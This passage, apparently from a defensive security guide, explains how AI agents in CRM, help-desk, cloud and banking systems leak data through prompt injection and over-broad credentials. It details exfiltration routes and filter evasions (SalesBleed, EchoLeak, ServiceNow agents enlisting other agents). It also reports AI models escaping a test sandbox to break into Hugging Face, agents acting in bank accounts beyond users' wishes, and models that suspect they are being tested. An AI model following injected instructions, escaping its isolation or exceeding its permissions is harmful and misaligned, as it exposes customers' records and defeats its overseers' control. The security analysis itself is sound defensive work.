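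The list of approved addresses also needs maintenance. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an address is approved for the whole organisation, not only for its agents. A marketing team that adds an address for a web page may therefore also open an outward channel for an agent it doesn't know about. Administrators can also use wildcards, so that one entry covers every site under a domain. PromptArmor, another security vendor, advises against wildcards that cover sites where the public can post material, and recommends blocking images from any approved domain that doesn't need to supply them. ForcedLeak suggests that each entry should also have an owner who checks that the organisation behind the domain still controls it.

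### SalesBleed

A year later, researchers got data out of Agentforce through the same web form despite the list. Zenity Labs reported three problems to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September under the name SalesBleed.

The first problem was in the filter that enforced Trusted URLs. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the filter mishandled some domain endings and some special sequences of characters. The filter was supposed to find the web addresses in an answer and remove any that were not on the list, but the browser then identified addresses separately. If the filter treated a string as ordinary text and the browser treated it as the address of an image, the browser requested the image. This could happen even with a perfectly maintained list, because the filter never compared that address with it.

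Infosecurity Magazine reports that the data left through DNS, the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address computers use. Before a browser can request an image, it has to look up the name of the server that holds it. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for every name under it. If a model writes a customer's details into one of those names, the owner can read them in the lookup, even if something then blocks the image request. This may help explain why, in Antipov's account, Agentforce could tell an employee that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already gone.

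The second problem involved Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. Slack fetches the page behind a link to build a preview. When Agentforce posted a link with data in its address, Slack contacted the attacker's server as soon as the message appeared. A policy in the employee's browser can't block this request, because it comes from Slack.

The third problem was in an action that let Agentforce reply in a Slack thread. It could post without asking anyone to confirm and without clearly showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could therefore use a company's agent to send phishing messages to its staff. The agent would be a confused deputy, as described earlier, because the attacker would be exploiting employees' trust in it.

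Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 2025 announced that agents would need a person's confirmation before updating contact details, cancelling orders or resetting passwords, and that the company was applying this measure to all standard Agentforce actions. The Slack reply belonged to a standard set of actions, yet in 2026 it still ran without confirmation. The notice may not have covered Slack, or Salesforce may have added the action later. Either way, a customer who read the notice and did not test the setting would have misunderstood what the agent could do without confirmation.

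Salesforce repaired the filter on 18 August, eleven weeks after the report, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed that the whole chain was fixed. Risky actions in Slack now require confirmation by default. Customers may still have malicious records in their databases. Antipov points out that the planted lead stayed in the table and could trigger the attack again each time someone asked about it, so an organisation that used Web-to-Lead should search its old leads rather than rely on the patch alone.

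### Why the fixes didn't last

After ForcedLeak and before SalesBleed, Capsule Security found another flaw in Agentforce, which it named PipeLeak. According to Claw Times, which summarises reports by CSO Online and VentureBeat, Capsule used a public lead form to make an agent fetch CRM data and email it out, with no limit on the amount.

| Flaw | Where the text came in | How the data got out | What Salesforce changed |
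|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Public lead form | Image on an expired but trusted domain | Took back the domain; enforced the list of trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak | Public lead form | Email | Required confirmation by default for email actions |
| SalesBleed | Public lead form | Image address that the filter missed; Slack link previews | Repaired the filter; required confirmation for risky Slack actions |

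In every route, as the first column shows, an outsider submitted text through the public form, and that text reached an agent that could query the customer database. After Salesforce blocked the path the researchers had used to send data out, the next team found another.

Salesforce's approach has some merit. Its customers want agents to process enquiries, so the company can't stop agents from reading them, and each fix made an attack harder. In 2025 an attacker needed $5 and a domain registrar, whereas in 2026 they needed to find an inconsistency between two pieces of software. But an attacker needs only one route for data to leave, so an organisation that depends on blocking routes has to find all of them, including those that a supplier adds later.

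A customer can break the route in the middle by limiting what the agent can read, a restriction Salesforce could not impose on everyone. An agent that sorts new enquiries rarely needs to read the accounts of existing customers. Zenity requested company names and deal sizes in its demonstration, but Infosecurity Magazine quotes its researchers as saying that the injection could have been used to request anything the agent's query tool could reach. If the tool can reach only the lead itself, the attacker can retrieve only what they entered in the form.

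### Two more ways out: EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a user's email and files. Aim Labs published it on 11 June 2025, three months before ForcedLeak. The outside text arrived in an email. Copilot retrieved it along with private material, then included that material in an image address in its answer. Copilot's content security policy should have blocked the request for that image, but the attack went through a Microsoft domain that the policy allowed. According to Zenity, the user did not have to click anything.

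EchoLeak and ForcedLeak therefore used the same channel and got past the same kind of safeguard in different ways. In EchoLeak, the trusted domain still belonged to Microsoft, so checking for expired domains would not have found the problem. A legitimate service on a trusted domain can pass requests elsewhere. Before approving a domain, a reviewer should find out whether it hosts redirects, file sharing or a service that fetches other addresses. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that many other agent platforms were vulnerable to the same class of attack.

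In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that let an attacker obtain details of private meetings without using a web address. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation, summarised the victim's private meetings and wrote the summary in a new calendar event. In many workplace configurations, the attacker could see that event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

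An address filter cannot catch this attack because the data never left Google's calendar. The private meetings moved to a place within it that the attacker could read. Regulated organisations have many such places, including a claim's status page, a comment on a support ticket, a shared folder for a solicitor and a message in a patient portal. For every record an agent can write to, the reviewer should find out who can read it by logging in as an outsider.

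### Demonstrations and real thefts

All the injection attacks above are demonstrations by researchers, mostly at companies that sell security products. They prove that these routes existed in real products but can't show how often criminals use such routes, which ForcedLeak's severity score doesn't measure either. In a statement to Infosecurity Magazine, reported in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce acknowledged the ForcedLeak flaw and described its patches but did not say whether anyone had exploited it.

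In two cases from 2026, outsiders took records from the same kind of system without using injection. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) covers an attack on Klue, a market-intelligence service that connects to its customers' CRM systems. On 11 June, attackers got into Klue with a credential created for an abandoned prototype. They added code that collected OAuth tokens, which give one service access to another, and used the tokens to query customers' databases directly. Huntress, a security company, confirmed that it had lost business contacts, price quotes and other sales data. Some of its staff received an extortion email five days after the break-in.

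In the other case, the attacker reads records from Salesforce and ServiceNow portals as an anonymous guest, without a stolen key. Reco, a security company, has been tracking the activity. Help Net Security's *A stranger has been reading Salesforce and ServiceNow portals worldwide* (2026) reports that the targets include banks, telecom operators and public bodies, and that one portal logged more than 560,000 events from the same address. Both platforms give anonymous visitors a guest account, and the portals' owners had given those accounts permission to read the records, so the attacker got them without exploiting a software flaw.

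These thefts are a good reason to deal with old credentials and guest permissions before working on exotic injection routes. They are weaker evidence of how rare malicious injection is, because investigators know how to look for the traces left by a stolen token or an anonymous visitor. An injected agent queries the database with valid credentials, at the request of a real employee, and the logs may not include the text that influenced it. An organisation that keeps no record of what its agents read could mistake a theft by injection for normal use, or never notice it.

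The same review can cover attacks that use a language model and attacks that don't. If an agent's service account can open every customer's record, someone who steals its token could open them too. If the agent writes to a portal where the guest account has too many permissions, its notes may be public. Narrowing both accounts' access protects the records against either kind of attack.

### Applying the review to the complaints assistant

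Tarnbrook's assistant reads emails, web forms, scanned letters and attachments, all of which an outsider can write. It also reads closed cases, its own case notes and summaries of the attachments. The bank's systems produce these three, but each may repeat a complainant's words, so the reviewer adds them to the list of outside sources.

Its private stores are customer profiles, transactions, earlier complaints and closed cases, and its service account can open those of any retail customer.

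The reviewer then checks each outward channel.

| Channel | Who could receive the data | Does a handler approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement email | Whoever controls the address on the complaint | No |
| Image on the handler's screen | Whoever owns the image's server | No |
| Link on the handler's screen | Whoever owns the linked site | Only by choosing to click |
| Reply to the customer | Whoever controls the address on the complaint | Yes |
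| Request to the model's host | The hosting company | No, but the bank has a contract with it |

The acknowledgement alone can carry private data out. An outsider emails a complaint with instructions hidden in an attachment. The assistant reads them, searches for other customers, puts their details in the acknowledgement and sends it to the address the outsider supplied. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a demonstration with almost the same design. In it, an agent that read incoming email fetched as many records from a company's CRM as would fit in one message and sent them to the attacker without human involvement.

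Tarnbrook could require a handler to approve every acknowledgement. That would close one exit, but the image on the handler's screen would still send the data when the handler opens the case. If the bank blocked images too, data could still leave through the links. The bank would be repeating the sequence at Salesforce on a smaller scale. It can't cut off the outside text either, because the assistant's job is to read complaints.

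The bank should cut the service account's access to customers other than the complainant, because a large theft through any exit in the table depends on that access. Once the bank's own code identifies the complainant and the record system blocks all other customers' records for the rest of that session, an instruction to search for other customers returns nothing to send. The closed cases also contain other people's details, so the assistant should be able to search only copies from which the bank has removed the names and account numbers. Handlers lose very little, since they seldom need one customer's transactions to answer another customer's complaint.

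A smaller problem remains, which is that someone could complain in the name of a real customer, Mrs Okafor, from an address that isn't hers. The assistant would correctly open her record, and the acknowledgement could reveal her transactions to the impostor. Tarnbrook also replaces the model's acknowledgement with a fixed message that contains only a case number and a date, and it turns off images on the handler's screen. Both changes are cheap, and neither has to protect every customer's data by itself.

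The assistant can still give a false summary, propose a payment that nobody owes, or save a misleading case note that it will read again if the case reopens. None of these shows up as a leak. For each one, the reviewer asks what a handler sees before acting. The screen currently opens on the summary, with the original complaint two clicks away, so the bank puts the two side by side and requires the handler to open the complaint before releasing any money.

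The attachment summariser needs a separate review. It reads documents from outsiders, some of which contain customers' medical or financial details, and sends them to a model whose operator Tarnbrook has not yet identified. The bank can't rule out that private data could leave through the model, so it switches the feature off until the supplier identifies the operator.

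## Limiting what an agent may read and do

Tarnbrook Bank wants its complaints assistant to open only the complainant's record. The bank has to change the credential the assistant uses, because an agent has only the access its credential gives it. When the model generates a request for a customer's transactions, application code sends it to the record system with a credential attached, such as a password, key or token. The record system looks up which account the credential belongs to and what that account may do. The request doesn't show whether an employee's question or a planted sentence prompted it.

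Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. This is harder for an agent than for most software because the task changes with every case. The assistant may need Mrs Okafor's record at 10:00 and another customer's at 10:15, so a fixed list of permissions broad enough for its whole job gives it far more access than any one case needs.

### Three ways to give an agent access

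Many applications use a shared service account, a single login for every case. It is easy to set up and works when no employee is logged in. But the account needs enough access for any case that might arrive, so an instruction injected into one complaint can reach every customer's records. The record system's logs also show the same account for every request, which makes it hard to tell later which case a request belonged to.

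The application can instead give the agent the rights of the employee using it, which the organisation has already set. A junior handler who can't open colleagues' accounts can't open them through the agent either. This fails when the employee has wide rights, because an administrator who asks an agent to sort one ticket gives it administrator access while it reads the ticket. It also doesn't suit an agent that runs with no employee present.

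A narrow, short-lived credential covers a single task. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends something similar for banks in *The Agentic Imperative*, with agent identities that the bank creates and withdraws as the work requires. At Tarnbrook it could work like this:

1. A handler opens a case, and the bank's ordinary code matches the complaint to a customer.
2. A separate service issues a token that names the case, the customer and the permitted operations, such as reading transactions and saving a note. It expires after 15 minutes.
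3. Application code attaches the token to each request. The token never enters the context, so the model can't reveal it.
4. The record system checks the token every time and refuses requests for any other customer.

The token should carry only rights that the handler holds and the case justifies, so that the assistant cannot bypass the handler's restrictions.

This is the best of the three arrangements for an agent that reads outsiders' text, but it takes the most engineering, and some older systems accept only a username and password. It also depends on the first step, because if an impostor complains in Mrs Okafor's name, the bank will issue a valid token for her record. A token may also expire halfway through a long task, and engineers who keep extending its life will eventually have something close to a shared account again. The service that issues the tokens needs strong protection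 because whoever controls it can open any record.

### Enforcing the limit outside the model

Checks on what an agent may read and do have to happen in code that the model's output cannot change. The model will usually comply with a line in the system prompt such as "open only the complainant's record", but nothing guarantees that it will.

The design of the tool does much of this work. Compare two versions of a search function:

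```
search_transactions(customer_id, months)
search_transactions(months)
```

In the first version, the model supplies the customer number, so an injected instruction can change it. In the second, application code takes the number from the token, and the model can choose only how many months to search. A payment tool can likewise accept the amount from the model and take the payee's account from the customer's file.

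The database should also enforce the restriction, in case another tool has a bug or somebody adds a tool without it. This check is essential if the agent writes its own database queries, because there is no fixed argument to remove. Many databases offer row-level security, a rule attached to a table that filters every query, whatever its wording. The rule must take the customer's identity from the credential, because an attacker can change any setting that the query itself can change.

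### ServiceNow: one agent enlists another

ServiceNow sells help desk software, and its Now Assist platform lets agents work on tickets. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that a user with very few permissions could use these agents to read a ticket that the system would not let the user open.

Costello created an account that could submit tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in a ticket's description. An administrator then gave the ticket to an agent whose job was to read and categorise it. That agent had no tool for changing records, but the platform lets agents find one another when a task exceeds their own abilities, and it enlisted a second agent that could read and update tickets. The second agent, running with the administrator's rights, opened a ticket Costello's account could not read and copied its contents into his own ticket.

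ServiceNow's access rules worked as written, denying Costello access and granting it to the administrator. The agents were confused deputies, and running them with the current user's rights made the attack worse because that user was an administrator. In other tests, Costello had agents give an attacker the administrator role and send records outside by email where it was available. ServiceNow's own prompt-injection protection was enabled throughout.

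Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". By default, ServiceNow groups agents deployed to the same channel into one team and lets them discover one another. The company confirmed to AppOmni that it intended this behaviour and updated its documentation to explain the risks. It has a reasonable case, since customers can change these settings and many tasks need more than one agent.

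AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits from concern about them, but its criticism of the defaults is still persuasive. Someone who reviewed the categorising agent alone would have approved it as harmless. But it could also use the tools of the other agents in its team, which the platform had assembled automatically. A reviewer therefore has to consider the combined permissions of the whole team.

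AppOmni advises customers to give each team only the agents that one task needs and to require a person's approval before a tool changes records or sends email. It also warns against a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* covers these findings and a separate flaw that let someone without a login impersonate a legitimate user. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed that flaw on most of the systems it hosts. A customer who installed the patch but did not change the team settings would still be exposed to the planted ticket.

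### Vertex AI: taking over the agent's identity

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's service for building and running models and agents. Google creates special accounts, here called service identities, that let the service reach a customer's data. *Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber, describes two ways a user with few rights could take over one of these identities. Neither involves tricking a language model.

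In one route, the researchers started with permission to update a deployed agent and replaced the code of one of its tools with their own. When someone next used the tool, their code ran on the agent's machine and obtained the credential of the attached service identity. With that credential they could read every chat session, the agents' memories and files in the project's storage, none of which the update permission covers.

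The other route began with the Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only. In projects running Ray, a system that spreads computing work across many machines, a Viewer could use Google's console to open a command line with full control of the main machine. The Viewer could then collect the credential of the machine's service identity, and that credential gave read and write access to stored files and databases.

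Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. Unless Google changes the design, customers have to assume that anyone who can alter an agent's code has all of the agent's permissions.

In *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the same agent service's default identity could read all the stored files in a customer's project. The identity could also download Google's private software images, although Google confirmed that other controls prevent the identity from altering them. After the report, Google rewrote its documentation and recommended that customers attach a dedicated account with only the permissions their agent needs.

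Both investigations also show that when one of two independent limits is too broad, the other can still block access. In Google Cloud, a role determines what an identity may do, a token's scope determines which services will accept the token, and a request must satisfy both. In the Ray case, the role allowed the identity to obtain credentials for other accounts, but the token's scope blocked it. Unit 42 found the reverse, where the scopes covered Gmail and Google Drive but the identity had no permission to read them. An organisation should therefore set both limits narrowly.

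### What US banks were doing by November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several US banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

Most of what is public about the banks' response comes from a single Reuters report. A Japanese version, Reuters' *米大手銀行、AIエージェントの暴走防止で管理強化 OpenAI事案を受け*, has a New York dateline of 23 November. A German version, cash.ch's *Insider*, and The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* are also credited to Reuters. The fullest English text is Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. These articles are one piece of evidence, which relies mainly on unnamed people, and the number of people supporting each claim varies.

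| What banks were reportedly doing | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, including critical systems | 4 |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, and reviewing ways to disconnect agents | 4 |
| Testing or extending controls that keep passwords, activity records and security settings away from agents | 3 |
| Restricting agents' credentials and isolating test systems from daily operations | 2 |
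| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | 1 |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 |
| Recording what each agent accessed and did, and whether a person approved it | 1 |

The report doesn't name any bank that uses these measures, so it can't show how common they are. Some of the measures predate the Hugging Face incident. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* cited a Wall Street Journal report that some banks' agents already had company logins. BNY had restricted its agents' access to company information, and one agent sent its software repairs to a manager for approval.

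The measures protect against different failures. Isolated test systems address the Hugging Face incident most directly, since it began in a test. Shielded logs stop an agent from altering the evidence of its actions, but don't prevent those actions. A time limit can stop an agent that has worked for hours towards the wrong goal, but an agent may carry out an injected instruction in seconds. Restricted credentials are probably the most useful measure in the table against prompt injection. One source similarly concludes from the July incident that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions.

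### Customers' own agents

A bank can choose the credentials of its own agents, but customers may give their agents a password without telling the bank. According to Journal de l'économie's *Des bots d'IA entrent dans les comptes bancaires des utilisateurs sans invitation*, Axios reported on 22 October 2026 that several large US banks had found unapproved agents in customers' accounts.

If an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't tell from the password alone whether the visitor is the customer, an agent following the customer's wishes, an agent exceeding them, or a thief. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish an authorised agent from a rogue one, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

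In most of the reported cases, users seem to have delegated tasks to the agents. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Madison Mills of Axios explains that the agents were largely following users' instructions, in breach of the banks' terms. She also found apparent exceptions, including an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected that customers sharing their passwords with an agent was in no way a cyberattack.

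There may still be few such agents. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Charles Schwab, a brokerage, was blocking attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, called the number "not many" in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. Those figures cover only the agents that Schwab recognised.

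Several banks block these logins. Citigroup refuses them but allows read-only access through approved open-banking providers, and Schwab is developing its own read-only connections. With a separate connection, the customer doesn't have to share a password. The bank can see that an agent is acting, without having to guess from behaviour who has logged in, and can limit what the agent reads and cancel its access.

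Read-only access prevents transfers, but an agent that has read an account can still pass the details to someone else. If a bank lets agents make payments, a valid connection proves that the customer authorised the agent, but not that they wanted a particular transfer. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, has argued that a human should remain involved when money leaves an account.

It is also unclear who would bear a loss. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, from the technology site Engadget, argues that US law would treat the transfer as the customer's voluntary act, so a refund would be very unlikely. International Business Times UK is more cautious and expects the answer to depend on the circumstances, the law and the contract.

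New payment standards may eventually help control agents' spending. *SoK*, a survey of agents in commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a proposed Ethereum standard with built-in spending limits and a way to withdraw an agent's authority. The standard was still a draft in early 2026 and was little used, so for now banks have to set such limits in their own systems.

### When human approval helps

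AppOmni's advice to ServiceNow customers and Moynihan's view of payments both rely on a person to stop a bad action. Experiments suggest that people often fail to, especially when they must approve many actions in a row.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 people to work with Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

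An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic was promoting that check as a replacement for manual approval. The testers also had nothing at risk, so a bank employee releasing real money might do better than they did. The decline during a session is more likely to carry over to offices, where repetitive approval is also common. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

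People also approve bad actions because the request lacks information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy individual invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, so the request looks fine to anyone who can't see the file's contents.

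They tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
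| The above, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging that information is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse in real use, because about half the requests in the study were attacks, which gave them a reason to stay alert.

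An organisation should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the action's consequences when it does. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable sequence in which fixed rules first block actions that are never acceptable, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it.

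At Tarnbrook, the payment tool would reject any payment to an account that isn't on the customer's file. The fixed acknowledgement would go out without approval. A handler would still decide on each goodwill payment, and ordinary code would show the handler the amount, payee and policy limit beside the original complaint.

Another option is for the user to approve a whole plan at the start, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as an alternative to step-by-step prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to read plans more carefully. However, they may be rejecting plans they consider inefficient, and the figures don't show that they notice attacks. An injected instruction can also arrive in a document the agent opens after the user approves the plan, so the tools have to refuse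 any step outside the plan.

Too many approval requests can lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

### How much a refund agent can lose

Since some bad actions will get through, the organisation should also limit the total damage. For an agent that pays refunds, the largest possible loss before anyone notices is

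$$L = c \times r \times t$$

where *c* is the cap on each refund, *r* is the maximum number of refunds an hour and *t* is the number of hours until someone detects the problem and stops the agent. With a £200 cap, 10 refunds an hour and six hours to detection, the limit is £200 × 10 × 6 = £12,000.

Halving any of the three terms halves the possible loss, so the best one to reduce is the one whose reduction disrupts normal work least. Suppose the agent pays about 40 refunds a day, never more than five in an hour, and four of the 40 are above £100.

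| Change | Largest loss | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 refunds an hour, down from 10 | £6,000 | One setting; no delays at past volumes |
| Cap of £100, down from £200 | £6,000 | Staff handle four refunds a day |
| Detection within 3 hours, down from 6 | £6,000 | More frequent checks, including at night |

Here the hourly limit is the least disruptive because the organisation allowed twice as many refunds per hour as it ever needed. If refunds came in bursts, such as after a billing error, the same limit would delay many customers. A lower cap on the amount of each refund might then be less disruptive, provided most refunds were small.

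Detection time is the hardest term to estimate. The calculation should use the longest possible gap between checks, not the average. If nobody checks between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, the gap is 62 hours, and the original settings allow a loss of £124,000. Limiting total refunds to £2,500 in any 24-hour period would cap the loss over that weekend at £7,500, but an attacker who used up the allowance would also delay refunds to honest customers.

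The payment tool has to enforce all of these limits, and it has to apply them to all sessions combined. If the hourly limit applied to each session separately, an attacker with 20 sessions could take £240,000 in six hours under the original settings.

The same calculation works for private records. An agent that can run 100 searches an hour, each returning 50 customers' records, could expose 30,000 records in six hours. If each credential opens one customer's record and the bank issues no more than 10 credentials an hour, the agent could expose at most 60 records in that time.

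## Choosing defences against prompt injection

A £100 cap or a single-customer credential limits the damage from a successful prompt injection. Tarnbrook Bank also wants fewer injections to succeed against its complaints assistant. It can use one or more of three families of defence.

| Family | How it works | Who does the work | Main cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to rank the user's request above text in documents | The model's developer | Fewer models to choose from |
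| Marking and filtering | The application marks outside text, or a classifier looks for attacks in it | The bank or a supplier | False alarms and some delay |
| Isolation | The application's design stops outside text from choosing actions | The bank's engineers | Tasks the assistant can no longer do |

Training and filtering make each injection attempt less likely to succeed. Isolation can rule out some attacks whatever their wording, but only for the actions that the design covers.

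### Training a model to rank its instructions

A developer can strengthen a model's ranking of its sources by training it on examples in which a document or tool result contains an instruction and the correct reply continues the user's task. A bank that rents a hosted model can't do this training itself, so its main decision is which model to rent.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks protects a model less than the first tests suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined one such defence, MetaSecAlign, which had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents. A program that kept rewriting its attacks in response to the results succeeded 96% of the time. Years earlier, researchers working on image classifiers had found that useful robustness came only from generating new attacks during training.

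Large developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. The widest comparison here comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. It uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. All the figures below except the one for Opus 4.8 are from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who quotes the card at length in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Opus 4.8 figure is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

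| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The best and worst models differ more than twentyfold, so the choice of model matters a good deal. But Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models did best. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is little use for checking the results. According to VentureBeat, it covers only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services, and it reports a robustness score where higher is better.

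*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests of a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tasks, it largely matched Anthropic's most capable models. On a Gray Swan benchmark it was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. A bank that moves its complaints handling to a cheaper model such as Haiku should compare injection results as well as prices.

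### What a success rate leaves out

How well a model resists prompt injection can depend on what it is doing. In a coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without extra safeguards. When it worked through a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

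Extra safeguards made far more difference in a browser, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without them and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. A buyer should check whether such a figure includes safeguards and whether its own contract includes them too, because a bank that calls the model directly may not get the protections built into the developer's browser product.

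Even if none of 129 independent scenarios produces a successful attack, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. This bound assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, which nobody can guarantee.

Some models also seem to notice when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. How this suspicion affects injection test results is unknown, but it is another reason for a bank to test its own application with realistic complaints before release.

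### Why a 1% failure rate may be too high

Suppose each attempt at injection succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but it rises back to about 63% if the attacker can make 1,000 attempts. Tarnbrook is exposed to repeated attempts because complaints are free to send and it has to read all of them.

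We can compare the formula with published results. The Opus 4.5 figures in this table are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
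| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

In every row the attackers did worse than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. When *p* varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average *p* overestimates the chance of success on a scenario picked at random. In an extreme case, every attack might succeed in one scenario out of 100 and none in the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 1%, and 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would still succeed only 1% of the time.

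The formula can give too low an answer because real attackers don't pick at random. An attacker who discovers that scanned invoices work better than emails will send invoices, and for one who learns from each failure, *p* rises with every attempt. A bank can reduce the number of attempts by limiting how many complaints one sender can submit to the assistant, although an attacker may use many addresses.

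These results suggest limiting an injected assistant to actions that can be undone. Willison (2026) thinks training has made attacks much harder to carry out, but still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. He was commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and he pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* likewise describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. That rate may be tolerable if the result is a bad draft that a handler can delete, but it is much harder to accept if the result is a leaked medical record, which can't be recalled.

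### Marking and filtering outside text

The easiest defences to implement change only the text in the model's context. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and adds an instruction to treat them differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document so that the model is less likely to stray from the request. An engineer can add either in an afternoon, but they work only if the model acts on the markers or the reminder.

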